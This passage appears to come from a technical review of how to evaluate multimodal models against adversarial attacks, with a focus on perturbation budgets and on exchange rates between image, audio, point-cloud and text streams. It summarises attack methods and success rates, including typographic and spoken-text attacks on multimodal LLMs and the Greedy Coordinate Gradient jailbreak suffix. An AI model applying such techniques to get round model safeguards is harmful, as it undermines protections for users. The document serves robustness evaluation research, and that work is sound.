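Avg = (accuracy under audio attack + accuracy under video attack + accuracy under joint attack) / 3

On Kinetics-Sounds, the undefended fusion model averages 23.61 under FGSM, and a video-only model averages 34.50. Most of the video-only model's average comes from its score under the audio attack, which can't affect it.

To correct for this, they propose a relative-improvement metric that adds clean accuracy and compares the total with that of the undefended model:

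RI = (clean accuracy + Avg) of the defended model − (clean accuracy + Avg) of the undefended model

On MIT-MUSIC under FGSM, the video-only model scores (81.73 + 34.94) − (88.46 + 37.50) = −9.29, so the metric correctly penalises it. But on Kinetics-Sounds it scores +4.55, which counts as an improvement even though the model has no access to sound.

The problem gets worse as the attack gets stronger. Suppose an attack reduces every score it can affect to zero. The undefended fusion model then has an Avg of zero and keeps only its clean accuracy, c. A video-only model with clean accuracy v still scores v under the audio attack, so its Avg is v/3 and its relative improvement is

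v + v/3 − c = 4v/3 − c

This is positive whenever v is more than three quarters of c. With the MIT-MUSIC accuracies, 81.73 and 88.46, the video-only model would gain about 20 points without resisting any attack that reaches its input. The actual relative improvement for MIM is close to this, at +16.03. Tian and Xu acknowledge that PCL can do well on their metric without learning to use both streams effectively.

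Reporting all four accuracies separately avoids the problem, because readers can then see when attacking one stream makes no difference. Relying on fewer inputs can still be reasonable. On Kinetics-Sounds, the video-only model had 18.72% accuracy under the joint FGSM attack, compared with 8.09% for the fusion model, although its clean accuracy was about six points lower.

### Attacks that coordinate their changes

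Newer studies are hard to combine into one estimate of the extra damage. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes evaluation methods for multimodal robustness as fragmented, particularly outside models that combine images and text. But several recent studies suggest that a joint attack is stronger when the attacker coordinates the changes.

Zhang and colleagues designed a coordinated attack on audio and video that does more than try to cause a wrong answer. It also makes each stream's features steadier over time, so that the perturbation targets information that persists throughout the clip, and makes the audio and visual features less similar. The team trained eight models on Kinetics-Sounds, computed attacks on one and tested them on all eight. A plain FGSM attack on both streams succeeded up to 78.3% of the time on the model used to compute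 it, but only 31.7% on the other seven. The coordinated attack succeeded 95.2% of the time overall across the eight models. When the team computed it on seven models together, it succeeded every time on the eighth.

In *Push-Pull*, joint attacks designed without seeing inside TalkNet, and computed on a variant of it instead, had almost no effect on TalkNet itself. The later results suggest that such failures can be due more to the attack method than to any lasting protection. However, Zhang and colleagues attacked both streams in their main experiments, so those experiments don't measure how much of the damage an attack on one stream could have done.

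They also ran the coordinated attack on several defences, this time with full knowledge of each model. Models trained on attacked examples did 10.9 points better than the others, which included the defence by Tian and Xu. They list the odd-one-out defence of Yang and colleagues as a baseline, but don't include it among the defences they describe attacking in this comparison.

Fang, Fang and Wang (2026), in *Unveiling the Fragility of Vision-Language Models*, separate the effect of coordinating attacks on two inputs from the effect of attacking a second input at all. They tried to make LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, reply "I am sorry" whatever the input. They altered the image, the text prompt or both, and measured how close the reply was in meaning to "I am sorry", so a higher score means a stronger attack.

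| Attack on LLaVA | Average similarity to the target |
|---|---|
| None | 0.42 |
| Image only | 0.693 |
| Text only | 0.681 |
| Both, without joint optimisation | 0.793 |
| Both, with joint optimisation | 0.872 |

Altering the text as well as the image raised the score by about 0.10, and optimising the two changes together added another 0.08. These figures probably overstate the benefit of a joint attack. Fang and colleagues got an image-only score of 0.693 by removing the text part of their method, but an image-only attack from earlier work scored about 0.82 on the same model and images. The full method scores about 0.05 higher than that earlier attack. For general questions about an image, their image-only version scored 0.438, below the 0.472 they measured with no attack. The paper also gives the image budget as 8/255 in one place and 16/255 in another.

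Coordination can be much simpler than this. In *A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning*, Chen and Ghadiyaram (2026) altered videos by adding a spoken sentence that named the wrong object, misleading on-screen text, or both. These changes are easy to notice, so the test doesn't have the usual small perturbation budget. An attack counts as successful only if the model gives the wrong answer the attacker chose.

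On questions about what a video shows, attacks using only speech succeeded 24.27% of the time against Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, an open model that takes sound, video and text. Attacks using only on-screen text succeeded 50.34% of the time, and attacks using both to name the same wrong object succeeded 83.13% of the time. On questions about the sound, the rates were 34.93%, 46.17% and 83.43%, respectively.

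Other models may not be as easy to mislead. On the same questions about what a video shows, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview gave the attacker's answer only 0.15% of the time with speech and 1.53% with on-screen text. It was far more vulnerable on WorldSense, a multiple-choice benchmark, where the added speech or text stated one of the answer options. It gave the attacker's answer 32.18% of the time with speech alone and 41.01% with on-screen text, compared with 10.03% with no attack.

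## What does a perturbation budget measure in images, point clouds, audio and text?

Every score under attack depends on ε, and the evaluator must specify what ε limits. In an image it may limit the change to each pixel, in a point cloud the distance each point moves, and in a sentence the number of words the attacker replaces. Evaluators usually want the limit to keep people from noticing the attack, and sometimes also to reflect what an attacker could physically do. Common measures are only rough proxies for both.

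### Images

A colour image stores three values for each pixel, each from 0 to 255. A typical budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change each value by up to 8, about 3% of the range. This budget limits the ℓ∞ norm, which is the size of the largest change to any single value. *Adversarial Attacks in Multimodal Systems* (Kapoor, Pradhan and colleagues, 2025) surveys attacks that use this norm and three others. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, the ℓ1 norm is the sum of their sizes, and the ℓ0 norm is the number of values (or pixels) that change.

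Engineers also describe distortion by its peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels. It compares the root-mean-square (RMS) change, which is the square root of the average squared change, with the largest value the image can hold:

PSNR = 20 log₁₀(largest possible value / RMS change)

Every 20 decibels corresponds to a tenfold difference in amplitude. If an attacker changes every value by exactly 8 steps, the PSNR is 20 log₁₀(255/8), or about 30.1 dB. Any other attack within the same budget changes some values by less, so its PSNR is higher.

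A small patch can have the same PSNR. Take an image of 224 × 224 pixels, with values rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

| Measure | Every value changed by 8/255 | A 7 × 7 patch turned from black to white |
|---|---|---|
| Largest change (ℓ∞) | 0.031 | 1 |
| ℓ2 norm | 12.2 | 12.1 |
| ℓ1 norm | 4,722 | 147 |
| Pixels changed (ℓ0) | 50,176 | 49 |
| PSNR | 30.1 dB | 30.1 dB |

A viewer could easily miss the first change but would probably see the second. If an evaluator reports only an ℓ2 budget or a PSNR, readers therefore can't tell which kind of attack the model resisted.

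None of these norms closely matches human vision. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel greatly changes many pixel values, especially along edges, but the picture looks the same. Kapoor and colleagues list attacks that rotate, scale or warp an image or alter its colours, and norm budgets measure those changes poorly too.

Patch attacks usually limit the area instead, and let the attacker choose any values inside it. Wang and colleagues combine both kinds of limit in some tests of their car detector. They multiply the perturbation by a mask that is zero outside the boxes around cars, and keep the ε limit inside. This imitates an attacker who can alter the cars but not the rest of the scene. An area in pixels doesn't correspond to a fixed physical size, because a sticker covers about a quarter as many pixels when the camera is twice as far away.

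Some attacks have no stated budget. *VIP* (Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2025) alters an image so that a vision-language model overlooks a chosen object, and its main experiments set no limit on the perturbation's norm. The algorithm still implies a limit. Each step changes a value by at most a fixed amount α, so N steps change it by at most αN. An evaluator can measure the perturbation afterwards to compare such an attack with others.

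### Point clouds

Pixels sit on a fixed grid, but a point cloud is a list of positions in space, and an attacker may move, add or remove points. The simplest budget limits how far each point moves. Wang and colleagues set this limit at 0.3 metres. If it applies to each coordinate separately, as is usual for the ℓ∞ norm, a point can move up to 0.52 metres diagonally.

Many other studies don't measure perturbations in metres. *Generating 3D Adversarial Point Clouds* (Xiang, Qi and Li, 2018) samples 1,024 points from each computer-designed object and rescales them to fit inside a ball of radius 1. When points were moved to make a classifier choose a particular wrong class, the average perturbation had an ℓ2 norm of 0.30. If every point moved the same distance, each would move about 0.0095. On a car 4.5 metres long, that would be roughly 2 centimetres, far less than the 0.3 metres in the driving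 experiments. The two studies attack different models, so we can compare their budgets this way but not the models' robustness.

Norms need every altered point to have a counterpart in the original, so they don't work when the attacker adds points. Xiang and colleagues use two other measures for that case. Let S be the original cloud and S′ the altered one. For each point y in S′, find the nearest point x in S and square the distance between them. Then

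Hausdorff distance = the largest of these squared distances

Chamfer distance = the average of these squared distances

Other versions leave the distances unsquared, or also measure from S to S′. In the one-way version above, deleting half the cloud gives a distance of zero, since every remaining point is still exactly where an original point was. Xiang and colleagues avoid this problem by not letting the attacker remove points.

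The Chamfer distance can hide a few extreme changes. Suppose a cloud has 1,000 widely spaced points and distances are squared. Moving one point half a metre away from all the others gives a Chamfer distance of 0.25/1,000 = 0.00025, and moving every point by 1.6 centimetres gives about the same value. The Hausdorff distance is 0.25 in the first case but about 0.00025 in the second. In *Eidos*, Zhang (2024) also criticises the Chamfer distance for working less well when a small share of the points are outliers.

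Xiang and colleagues found different attacks when they limited the Hausdorff distance than when they limited the Chamfer distance. The Hausdorff limit led to more added points (88 on average, compared with 51), while the Chamfer limit led to more obvious outliers. Both attacks fooled the classifier every time. They suggest combining the two distances.

Both distances also ignore some changes. The attack in *Minimal Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning on 3D Point Clouds* (2020) begins by adding copies of existing points, which leaves both distances at zero. Zero is reasonable there because the copies don't change the attacked network's output, but they might change the output of a detector that uses point density.

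When an attack moves points, the Chamfer distance can reflect the change in an object's shape better than a norm does. *Adversarial shape perturbations on 3D point clouds* (2019) points out that norms give no preference to moves along an object's surface. If the points on a flat door slide 5 centimetres across it, the door keeps its shape, but a norm includes the full 5 centimetres for every point. The Chamfer distance can stay small because each moved point may land near another point's original position.

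A budget can also limit the number of added objects. Xiang and colleagues placed one to three small clusters of points near an object, and their success rate rose from 78.8% with one cluster to 99.3% with three. But the number of clusters is not very informative without their size. The single clusters averaged 0.54 across at their widest, in a ball only 2 across.

A real LiDAR could not record many of the clouds these budgets allow. It sends out laser pulses in fixed directions and calculates a distance from each echo. An attacker who changes the timing of an echo moves a point nearer or farther along the beam, but not sideways. If neighbouring beams are 0.4 degrees apart, the gap between them at 20 metres is about 14 centimetres, and the sensor can't record a point inside that gap. Many sensors also keep only one or a few echoes per pulse, so a false point in front of a car may replace a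 real one. Xiang and colleagues attack objects that have points on every side, including sides a single sensor could not see. They leave open how an attacker could add such points in the real world, where spoofing hardware imposes further limits.

### Audio

A recording is a waveform, a series of amplitudes usually scaled to run from −1 to 1. Attackers can limit the largest change to any amplitude, just as they limit changes to pixels. To relate that change to the loudness of the recording, engineers use the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR):

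SNR = 20 log₁₀(RMS amplitude of the recording / RMS amplitude of the perturbation)

If the recording has an RMS amplitude of 0.1 and the attacker changes every amplitude by 0.06, the SNR is 20 log₁₀(0.1/0.06), or about 4.4 dB. The added noise then has 36% as much power as the recording.

Tian and Xu set ε to 0.06 for both the sound and the video frame in their defence experiments. Their sound input is a raw waveform with 11,025 amplitudes per second. The comparison below assumes that the waveform runs from −1 to 1 with an RMS amplitude of 0.1, and that the image runs from 0 to 1 with an RMS value of 0.5. It also assumes that the attack changes every value by the full 0.06, as FGSM normally does.

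| Measure | Image | Sound |
|---|---|---|
| Change to every value | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Ratio of peak value to noise | 24.4 dB | 24.4 dB |
| Ratio of RMS value to noise | 18.4 dB | 4.4 dB |
| Noise power as a share of signal power | 1.4% | 36% |

The sound budget is much looser than the image budget relative to the actual signal, although the two are equal relative to the largest possible value, which few sounds come close to. Part of the 14 dB gap comes from the image's average brightness, which has no equivalent in sound. If the evaluator subtracts that average and the remaining variation has an RMS of 0.25, the image's ratio is 12.4 dB and the gap falls to 8 dB. Other scales would change these figures again, so using the same ε doesn't make two budgets equal.

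A single SNR for a whole recording doesn't reflect changes in loudness. In a passage with an RMS amplitude of 0.01, the same 0.06 perturbation gives an SNR of −15.6 dB, so the noise has 36 times the power of the sound. *Disappeared Command* (2022) reports that attacks on speech recognition need much larger changes than attacks on images, which makes attacks that use methods borrowed from images hard to conceal.

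Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, replaced the amplitude limit with a model of hearing. A loud sound can make quieter sounds at nearby frequencies inaudible, an effect called masking. They used it as follows:

1. Cut the recording into overlapping windows of 2,048 samples, each starting 512 samples after the last, and measure the strength of every frequency in each window.
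2. Find the maskers, which are peaks that a person could hear in silence and that are the strongest in their narrow range of frequencies.
3. Calculate how strongly each masker hides the frequencies around it, and combine the results with the ordinary threshold of hearing. This gives a masking threshold for every frequency in every window.
4. Penalise the perturbation wherever it is stronger than the threshold.

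The attack first finds a small perturbation that makes the recogniser transcribe the recording as the attacker's chosen sentence. It then drops the amplitude limit and penalises the part of the perturbation above the masking threshold. The perturbation can therefore be stronger where the recording is loud than where it is quiet. Because the attack balances this penalty against success in producing the chosen sentence, some of the perturbation may remain above the threshold.

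All 1,000 attacks succeeded when the recogniser received the files directly. In a listening test, people reported noise in 19% of the original recordings, 23% of the masked attacks and 66% of attacks from an earlier method that limited amplitude. Listeners noticed the masked attacks more in a direct comparison, picking the original as more natural 66% of the time (guessing would give 50%). When Qin and colleagues also made the attacks work in simulated rooms, listeners heard noise in 83% of them and in 6% of the originals. Masking therefore doesn't guarantee that an attack is inaudible, particularly if it also has to work in a room with echoes.

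*Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues, 2018) used hearing models like those behind MP3 compression. *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (Ettenhofer, Schulze and Pizzi, 2023) applies masking and simulated room echoes while generating the attack, whereas most earlier methods adjusted the attack after generating it. All of these limits assume a human listener. If a recording goes straight from a file to a model, a masking limit is a poor guide to what an attacker could do.

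Some studies perturb a spectrogram, a grid that shows the strength of each frequency over time. Yang and colleagues used a budget of 0.8 for this in their kitchen-video tests, which means something quite different from 0.8 in a waveform. If the spectrogram stores the natural logarithm of amplitude, adding 0.8 multiplies the amplitude by about 2.2, an increase of 7 dB. Silent moments then stay nearly silent, whereas an attacker with a waveform budget can fill them with noise.

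A spectrogram attack may also produce a spectrogram that no real sound could have. With the window settings above, almost every sample of the waveform appears in four windows, so changing the sound in one window also changes its neighbours. An attacker who edits each cell of the grid independently ignores this overlap, so converting the result into a waveform and back would undo part of the attack. Qin and colleagues avoid this by altering the waveform and using the frequencies only to measure the change.

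### Text

Text has no equivalent of a slightly brighter pixel, because an attacker has to replace, add or delete whole characters or words. The usual budgets count these changes. Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another, and it can count either characters or words. Neither count tracks meaning reliably:

| Original | Altered | Word edits | Character edits | Meaning |
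|---|---|---|---|---|
| The film was terrible | The film was terible | 1 | 1 | Same |
| What is the plot? | What's the plot? | 2 | 2 | Same |
| The film was not bad | The film was bad | 1 | 4 | Reversed |

Kapoor and colleagues describe a set of simple replacement rules, such as changing "What is" to "What's". They also describe attacks that paraphrase the whole sentence, which can change many words but keep the meaning.

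Other attacks are designed to preserve meaning directly. According to Kapoor and colleagues, TextFooler deletes each word one at a time to measure how much the prediction changes, then replaces the most important words with similar ones. To set a budget on meaning, an evaluator can use a second model to turn the original and altered sentences into lists of numbers and require the lists to be close. This budget is only as reliable as the second model. For instance, a weak model may produce nearly identical lists for a sentence and its negation because they share most of their words.

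The right budget also depends on the purpose of the attack. Greedy Coordinate Gradient, another method in the survey, finds a string that makes a chatbot ignore its safety training when a user adds it to a request. The original request stays intact, so the relevant limit is the length of the added string. Similarity of meaning matters less because the attacker writes the whole message and only needs to deceive the model.

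Some researchers avoid the problem of discrete words by perturbing embeddings, as in the recommendation attacks of *Band Together*. A language model uses a fixed table to replace each word or word fragment with a list of numbers, called its embedding. Suppose a tiny table has two entries, (1, 0) and (0, 1). An attacker with a budget of 0.1 can change the first to (0.95, 0.05), but no entry has those numbers, so no typed text produces them. Real tables also have gaps between entries, so a model that fails under a small embedding attack may still resist every message a user could type, although the test can show how sensitive the model is.

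### Counting altered elements in every stream

Since an altered pixel and an altered word have no common unit of size, one solution is to count altered elements and ignore how much each one changes. MMCert, the defence by Wang and colleagues, does this. It treats each stream as a list of elements, such as pixels, 3D points or moments of sound, and gives the attacker a vector of limits, one for each stream:

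R = (r₁, r₂, …, r_T)

The attacker may use up every limit at once and give each altered element any value. Separate versions of the guarantee cover attackers who add or delete elements, since a norm on a fixed-length input can't describe additions or deletions. The elements of a text stream could be words, but the experiments cover only images with depth maps and video with sound.

In the emotion-recognition test, each clip has 108 video frames and 79,380 audio samples. MMCert randomly picks five frames and 1,000 audio samples, makes a prediction, repeats this 100 times and takes a vote. If an attacker alters eight elements in each stream, about 61% of possible picks contain nothing altered. Under the formula that Wang and colleagues prove, the guarantee then holds only if the winning answer leads the runner-up by about 78 percentage points. More than 40% of test clips met this condition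 with a correct answer.

With ten altered elements in each stream, the required lead rises to about 93 points, and the guarantee covered no clips. Even a unanimous vote in 100 trials only establishes, at the chosen confidence level, that the true share of votes is at least about 91.5%, so no clip could have passed, however robust the model was. The result therefore doesn't show that an attack succeeded. More trials would allow a stronger guarantee but require more computation.

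Counting altered elements avoids mixing metres with decibels, and it covers severe damage to a few elements, such as a patch of any colour. But attacks with equal counts can be very unequal. Eight video frames are 7.4% of a clip's frames and last about a quarter of a second, while eight audio samples are 0.01% of the sound and last about a third of a millisecond. Even at the largest ratio in the main experiments, four altered audio samples for every altered frame, the attacker can alter less than 1.5 milliseconds of audio.

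The count also excludes the attacks that most studies of images and sound use. Faint hiss changes nearly every audio sample, and an image perturbation of 8/255 can change every pixel. In the road-scene test, where each image has 465,750 pixels, changing every pixel by one barely visible step uses the largest possible budget, while turning a hundred pixels white uses a budget of only 100.

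## How can budgets for different inputs be put on one scale?

In their sentiment experiment, Yang and colleagues gave a model the words, voice and face of a person reviewing a film and asked whether the review was positive or negative. The plain concatenation model was right 79.82% of the time without an attack. An attacker lowered its accuracy to 56.92% by altering the sound, 51.23% by altering the video and 39.50% by altering the text. Accuracy can fall below the 50% expected from guessing because an attacker who knows the right answer can steer the model away from it.

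The attacker could change each number describing the sound by 0.8, each pixel value by 8/256, and one word in each sentence. The experiment doesn't establish that these budgets are equal, so text may look like the weakest stream only because it had the largest budget.

The model may also rely on text more than on the other streams. The *Supplementary Materials* of Yang, Lin and colleagues report accuracies of 78.64% for models that never receive sound, 73.36% for those that never receive video and 69.82% for those that never receive text. Removing each stream gives the same ranking as attacking it. The attacks lower accuracy by about 22 points more than removal does for sound and for video, and by about 30 points more for text, so reliance doesn't explain all of the harm. The rest could come from a fragile stream or a generous budget.

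An evaluator needs an exchange rate to separate these explanations, meaning a rule for how much change in one stream counts as equal to a given change in another. The budget-split adversary has one built in. If the full budgets are 2 units of colour and 0.3 metres of LiDAR displacement, each unit of colour the attacker uses reduces the available LiDAR displacement by 0.15 metres.

### Using the same number everywhere

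The simplest rule is to give every stream the same ε. Liao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness for Unified Multi-Modal Encoders via Efficient Calibration*, did this for models that map many kinds of input into one shared set of features. They ran AutoAttack, a standard bundle of four attacks, with limits of 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. These are the results for one model, UniBind, at the smallest limit:

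| Input | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy at 2/255 | Share of accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images (ImageNet) | 82.9 | 4.0 | 95% |
| Video (MSR-VTT) | 34.7 | 17.0 | 51% |
| Sound (ESC-50) | 70.6 | 7.7 | 89% |
| Point clouds (ModelNet40) | 71.8 | 0.0 | 100% |

Liao and colleagues conclude that sound and point clouds are especially vulnerable. Their figures don't support this for sound, because ImageNet accuracy fell by a larger share than sound accuracy in all three models they tested. The point-cloud score did fall to zero, but a limit of 2/255 means something different for point clouds than for images. If each cloud fits inside a ball of radius 1, the limit lets every coordinate move by up to 0.0078, or nearly 2 centimetres on a car 4.5 metres long. Setting an exchange rate between the two budgets requires deciding whether that is a smaller change than 2 steps of brightness in an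 image.

The number of values in each input adds another complication. If an attacker changes each of n values by ε, the total change in the ℓ2 norm is ε√n. At 8/255, this gives

colour image, 224 × 224 pixels: 8/255 × √150,528 ≈ 12.2

one second of sound, 16,000 samples: 8/255 × √16,000 ≈ 4.0

The two budgets are equal per value, but the image budget is three times as large in total. To make the totals equal, the evaluator would have to cut the image limit to about 2.6/255. A 9.4-second recording would have as many values as the image, so the budgets would match on both measures. Doubling the image's width and height would double its total budget to 24.3, even if the picture looked the same.

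Other recent work sets a separate budget for each stream. *Cross-Modal Backdoor Attack on Connector-based Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) uses 8/255 to 32/255 for images and 0.01 to 0.1 for audio and text. *Improving Generalizability and Undetectability for Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Pre-trained Models* (2025) limits audio to 0.01 and reports that its audio attacks are about as effective as its image attacks. That comparison, too, holds only for the budgets chosen. Searches for benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 found none that tested whether its budgets were equivalent across streams.

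### A fixed fraction of each input

An evaluator can instead tie the budget to the size of the input:

ε_i = λ‖x_i‖

Setting each stream's ℓ2 budget to λ times the norm of its input keeps the signal-to-noise ratio at or above 20 log₁₀(1/λ) in every stream, which is 20 dB for λ = 0.1. It also keeps the input's length n from affecting the allowed root-mean-square (RMS) change per value, because the norm of an input with a given RMS value grows with √n. For an image with an RMS value of 0.5 and a recording with an RMS amplitude of 0.1, λ = 0.06 allows RMS changes of up to 0.03 and 0.006, respectively.

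However, the norm depends on the choice of origin. Suppose a LiDAR records a car 20 metres away. Measured from the sensor, each point has a norm of about 20 metres, so a 1% budget allows an RMS shift of about 20 centimetres. Measured from the centre of the car, the points might have an RMS distance of 1.5 metres, and the same 1% allows 1.5 centimetres. Moving the origin therefore changes the budget more than tenfold. The rule also gives a silent recording no budget, although added noise would be easiest to hear there.

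Words have no natural norm, but an evaluator can limit the share of the text that changes. *Just Noticeable Difference for Large Multimodal Models* (2025) raises the share of altered characters and records how often a model's response changes. Counting whole words makes the steps coarse. One word is 25% of a four-word sentence and 5% of a twenty-word sentence, so a 3% budget allows no change to either. There is also no reason to think that a budget of 5% of the words is equivalent to one of 5% of the sound's amplitude.

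The distance between two examples doesn't depend on where the origin is. In *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) measured how far apart examples of different classes are. For handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, the smallest distance in their sample is 0.88, meaning that turning one image into another of a different class requires changing at least one pixel by at least that much. For traffic signs, the smallest distance is 0.07. A budget of 0.3 is therefore about a third of the smallest distance for digits but about four times the smallest distance for signs, even though both datasets consist of images.

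An evaluator could set every stream's budget at the same share of this distance, but this would work poorly when one stream doesn't determine the answer. A model given only the audio of the film reviews is right 59.32% of the time, so positive and negative reviews may sound almost alike, and the distance between them could be close to zero.

### A common budget inside the model

Feature extractors turn every stream into a list of numbers, so an evaluator can perturb those lists instead of the inputs. Yang and colleagues did this on EPIC-Kitchens with ε = 3 for each stream. The concatenation model's action accuracy fell to 0.0% whichever stream they attacked. With the odd-one-out defence, accuracy was 20.8% when they attacked video frames, 22.7% when they attacked motion and 23.5% when they attacked sound.

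This approach holds constant how far the features move at the point where the model combines them. It tests the fusion step separately from weaknesses in the feature extractors, and it works for inputs with no agreed limit on how much an attacker may change them, such as tables of hospital records.

The units of a feature are arbitrary. If an extractor multiplies all its outputs by ten and the first fusion layer divides its weights for that stream by ten, the model's predictions stay the same on every input, but a budget of 3 is only a tenth as strong. Setting the budget as a fraction of the feature norm, as Zhang and colleagues do, corrects for this rescaling but not for a shift. If the extractor adds a constant to its features and the fusion layer subtracts it, the predictions stay the same but the norm, and therefore the budget, changes.

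A feature budget, like a budget on word embeddings, may allow values that no real input produces. Even when a real input does produce them, reaching that input may require a barely visible change in one stream and a severe change in another.

### What people notice

An evaluator can compare budgets for pixels, sounds and words by measuring how easily people notice the changes. The evaluator makes attacks of several sizes in each stream, shows people an original and an altered version, and records how often they identify the altered one. Guessing gives 50%, so the budget for each stream could be the size at which people reach 75%, which makes attacks of that size equally likely to be noticed in every stream.

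A budget based on human perception depends on what the evaluator asks people. Qin and colleagues tested attacks that combined masking with robustness to simulated room echoes. Listeners identified the original recording 89% of the time, but when asked whether the two recordings were identical, they called them different only 71% of the time. Chen and Ghadiyaram played 16 people videos with speech added at seven volumes. At a volume setting of 0.25, people noticed the added voice in 69.6% of ratings but understood every word in only 4.3%. A budget based on noticing the voice would therefore be much smaller than one based on understanding it.

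*Can you hear me now?* (2020) found that people who can't freely report the content of distorted speech may still decipher it under other conditions. *On the Exploitability of Audio Machine Learning Pipelines to Surreptitious Adversarial Examples* (2021) notes that what a listener perceives also depends on expertise, equipment, volume and concentration, and that software can detect traces humans can't perceive.

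Existing studies also can't be combined into one scale. In a test by Ettenhofer and colleagues, 25 listeners rated 82% of original recordings as clean, compared with 36% of attacks designed around human hearing, a gap of 46 points. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023), readers suspected that a computer had altered 60.33% of attacked texts and 21.43% of originals, a gap of 39 points. The two gaps aren't directly comparable, despite their similar size, because the studies used different participants, questions and attacks. Searches found no study that used the same test for images, sound and text.

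Such a test would mean little for some inputs, such as the LiDAR point cloud, which passengers don't see. Readers in the text study spotted 45.28% of the altered words, so people can notice even a single replaced word. If the change has to go unnoticed, the one-word budget in the sentiment experiment may be quite generous.

### Equal damage to a model of one stream

Another option is to match budgets by their effect on accuracy. The evaluator trains a separate model on each input stream, attacks each model with increasing budgets, and chooses one budget per stream so that every model loses the same share of its accuracy.

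Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, worked out a procedure of this kind for different attacks on images, including simulated fog and snow:

1. For each attack and size, train models against that attack at a range of sizes and record the best accuracy any of them achieves.
2. Take six sizes of an ordinary ℓ∞ attack as the reference, and note the six accuracies.
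3. For every other attack, try sizes that double each time, from almost harmless up to one that leaves less than 25% accuracy or confuses people.
4. Keep the six sizes whose accuracies are closest to the reference.

A tested model's score is its total accuracy over the six sizes, divided by the total for the specially trained models and multiplied by 100. Applying this method to streams instead of types of attack would give a way to convert between the budgets for a multimodal model's different streams. It makes sense to use models already trained against the attack as the reference, because ordinary ones can lose nearly all their accuracy at very small budgets, as UniBind did at 2/255.

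This method can't show which stream is more fragile, because it sets the budgets so that attacks on each stream do equal damage to the separate models. If sound needs five times as much distortion as video to do the same damage, the method gives sound five times the budget, and the difference disappears from the scores. But if the fusion model's performance then drops more under an attack on one stream, that suggests the fusion step gives that stream too much influence.

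The evaluator also has to define equal damage. On the film reviews, a text-only model is right 75.23% of the time and a sound-only model 59.32%. Taking ten points off each would leave the text model well above guessing and the sound model below it. Halving each model's advantage over guessing gives targets of 62.6% and 54.7%, which is fairer but still a choice. A weak attack algorithm also distorts the match, because if its search misses the most harmful replacement words, the evaluator will compensate by allowing more replacements than necessary.

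### Equal effort for the attacker

For a deployed system, it may be most relevant to compare how much an attacker can change each input with the same money, time, skill and access. An evaluator would list realistic actions, such as printing a sticker, playing a sound near a microphone or typing a message, and estimate the resources each requires. The budget for each input would then be the largest change an attacker could make to it with a given amount of resources.

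The effort and money an attack takes rarely rise smoothly with ε, though. An attacker who can edit an image file can change one pixel or all of them with about the same effort. Someone who wants to spoof a LiDAR may have to buy equipment before moving any points, after which further changes take little more of either. Prices also fall and tools become more widely available, so the exchange rate would need regular updates.

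In MMCert, Wang and colleagues count altered elements because counts apply easily to many kinds of input. These counts don't measure effort, though. Replacing ten words may take a user ten seconds, while altering ten chosen LiDAR points may require a laboratory.

When the attack is a message, an evaluator can at least keep the content the same. Chen and Ghadiyaram did this with a text prompt, added speech and on-screen text. These are the success rates on WorldSense, in per cent:

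| Model | Text prompt | Speech | On-screen text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 76.90 | 60.57 | 73.22 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Preview | 36.64 | 48.33 | 49.82 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 53.82 | 43.41 | 56.72 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.56 | 32.18 | 41.01 |

The strongest channel differs between models, so no single ranking of channels applies to all of them. Matching the content across channels also doesn't determine how strongly each channel delivers it. In the listening study, raising the speech volume from 0.05 to 2 increased the success rate against Qwen from 21.9% to 54.7%. That difference is larger than any gap between channels in the table, so a quieter voice or smaller lettering could change the ranking.

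### Reporting a grid instead

An evaluator can avoid choosing an exchange rate by testing many pairs of budgets. Here is an invented example with two car detectors, A and B. Each cell gives the robust accuracy of A, then B, in per cent.

| | LiDAR clean | LiDAR 0.15 m | LiDAR 0.3 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera clean | 90 / 90 | 80 / 70 | 65 / 45 |
| Camera 1 unit | 75 / 80 | 60 / 58 | 45 / 35 |
| Camera 2 units | 50 / 62 | 40 / 42 | 25 / 20 |

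The top row and left column show the single-stream results, and the other cells show joint attacks. If 2 units of colour count as equal to 0.3 metres, A scores higher on both measures. Its lower single-stream score is 50%, against 45% for B, and its joint-attack score is 25%, against 20%. If 2 units count as equal to 0.15 metres, B scores higher on both, with 62% against 50% for the lower single-stream score and 42% against 40% under the joint attack. The detectors are the same in both cases, so a claim that one is "more robust" depends on the exchange rate.

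Such reversals happen even with a single stream. In *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019) proposed plotting errors against the whole range of budgets instead of reporting one threshold. Risse and colleagues later compared published image classifiers this way. At 1/255, a model with standard adversarial training made errors on 38% of images, and one trained with a different robust loss on 43%. At 8/255, the order reversed, with the first model making errors on 92% and the second on 73%. Of 22 recent papers they checked, 12 reported only one threshold.

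If A scored higher than B in every cell, it would stay ahead at any exchange rate for attacks at the tested budget pairs, because the rate only determines which cells to compare. Converting metres to centimetres, or amplitudes to decibels, wouldn't change the result either. Replacing a limit on each value with a limit on the total could change it, because that allows different attacks.

A model can have higher accuracy than another in every cell and still be less robust to an attacker who picks a different cell for each example. Suppose A fails on 20% of examples in each of two cells, with no overlap, while B fails on the same 25% in both. A has the higher accuracy in each cell, but an attacker who can use either cell on each example reduces A's accuracy to 60%, while B's stays at 75%. To cover the single-source and budget-split adversaries, the evaluator therefore has to record which examples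 fail in each cell and count those the model gets right under every attack the adversary may use.

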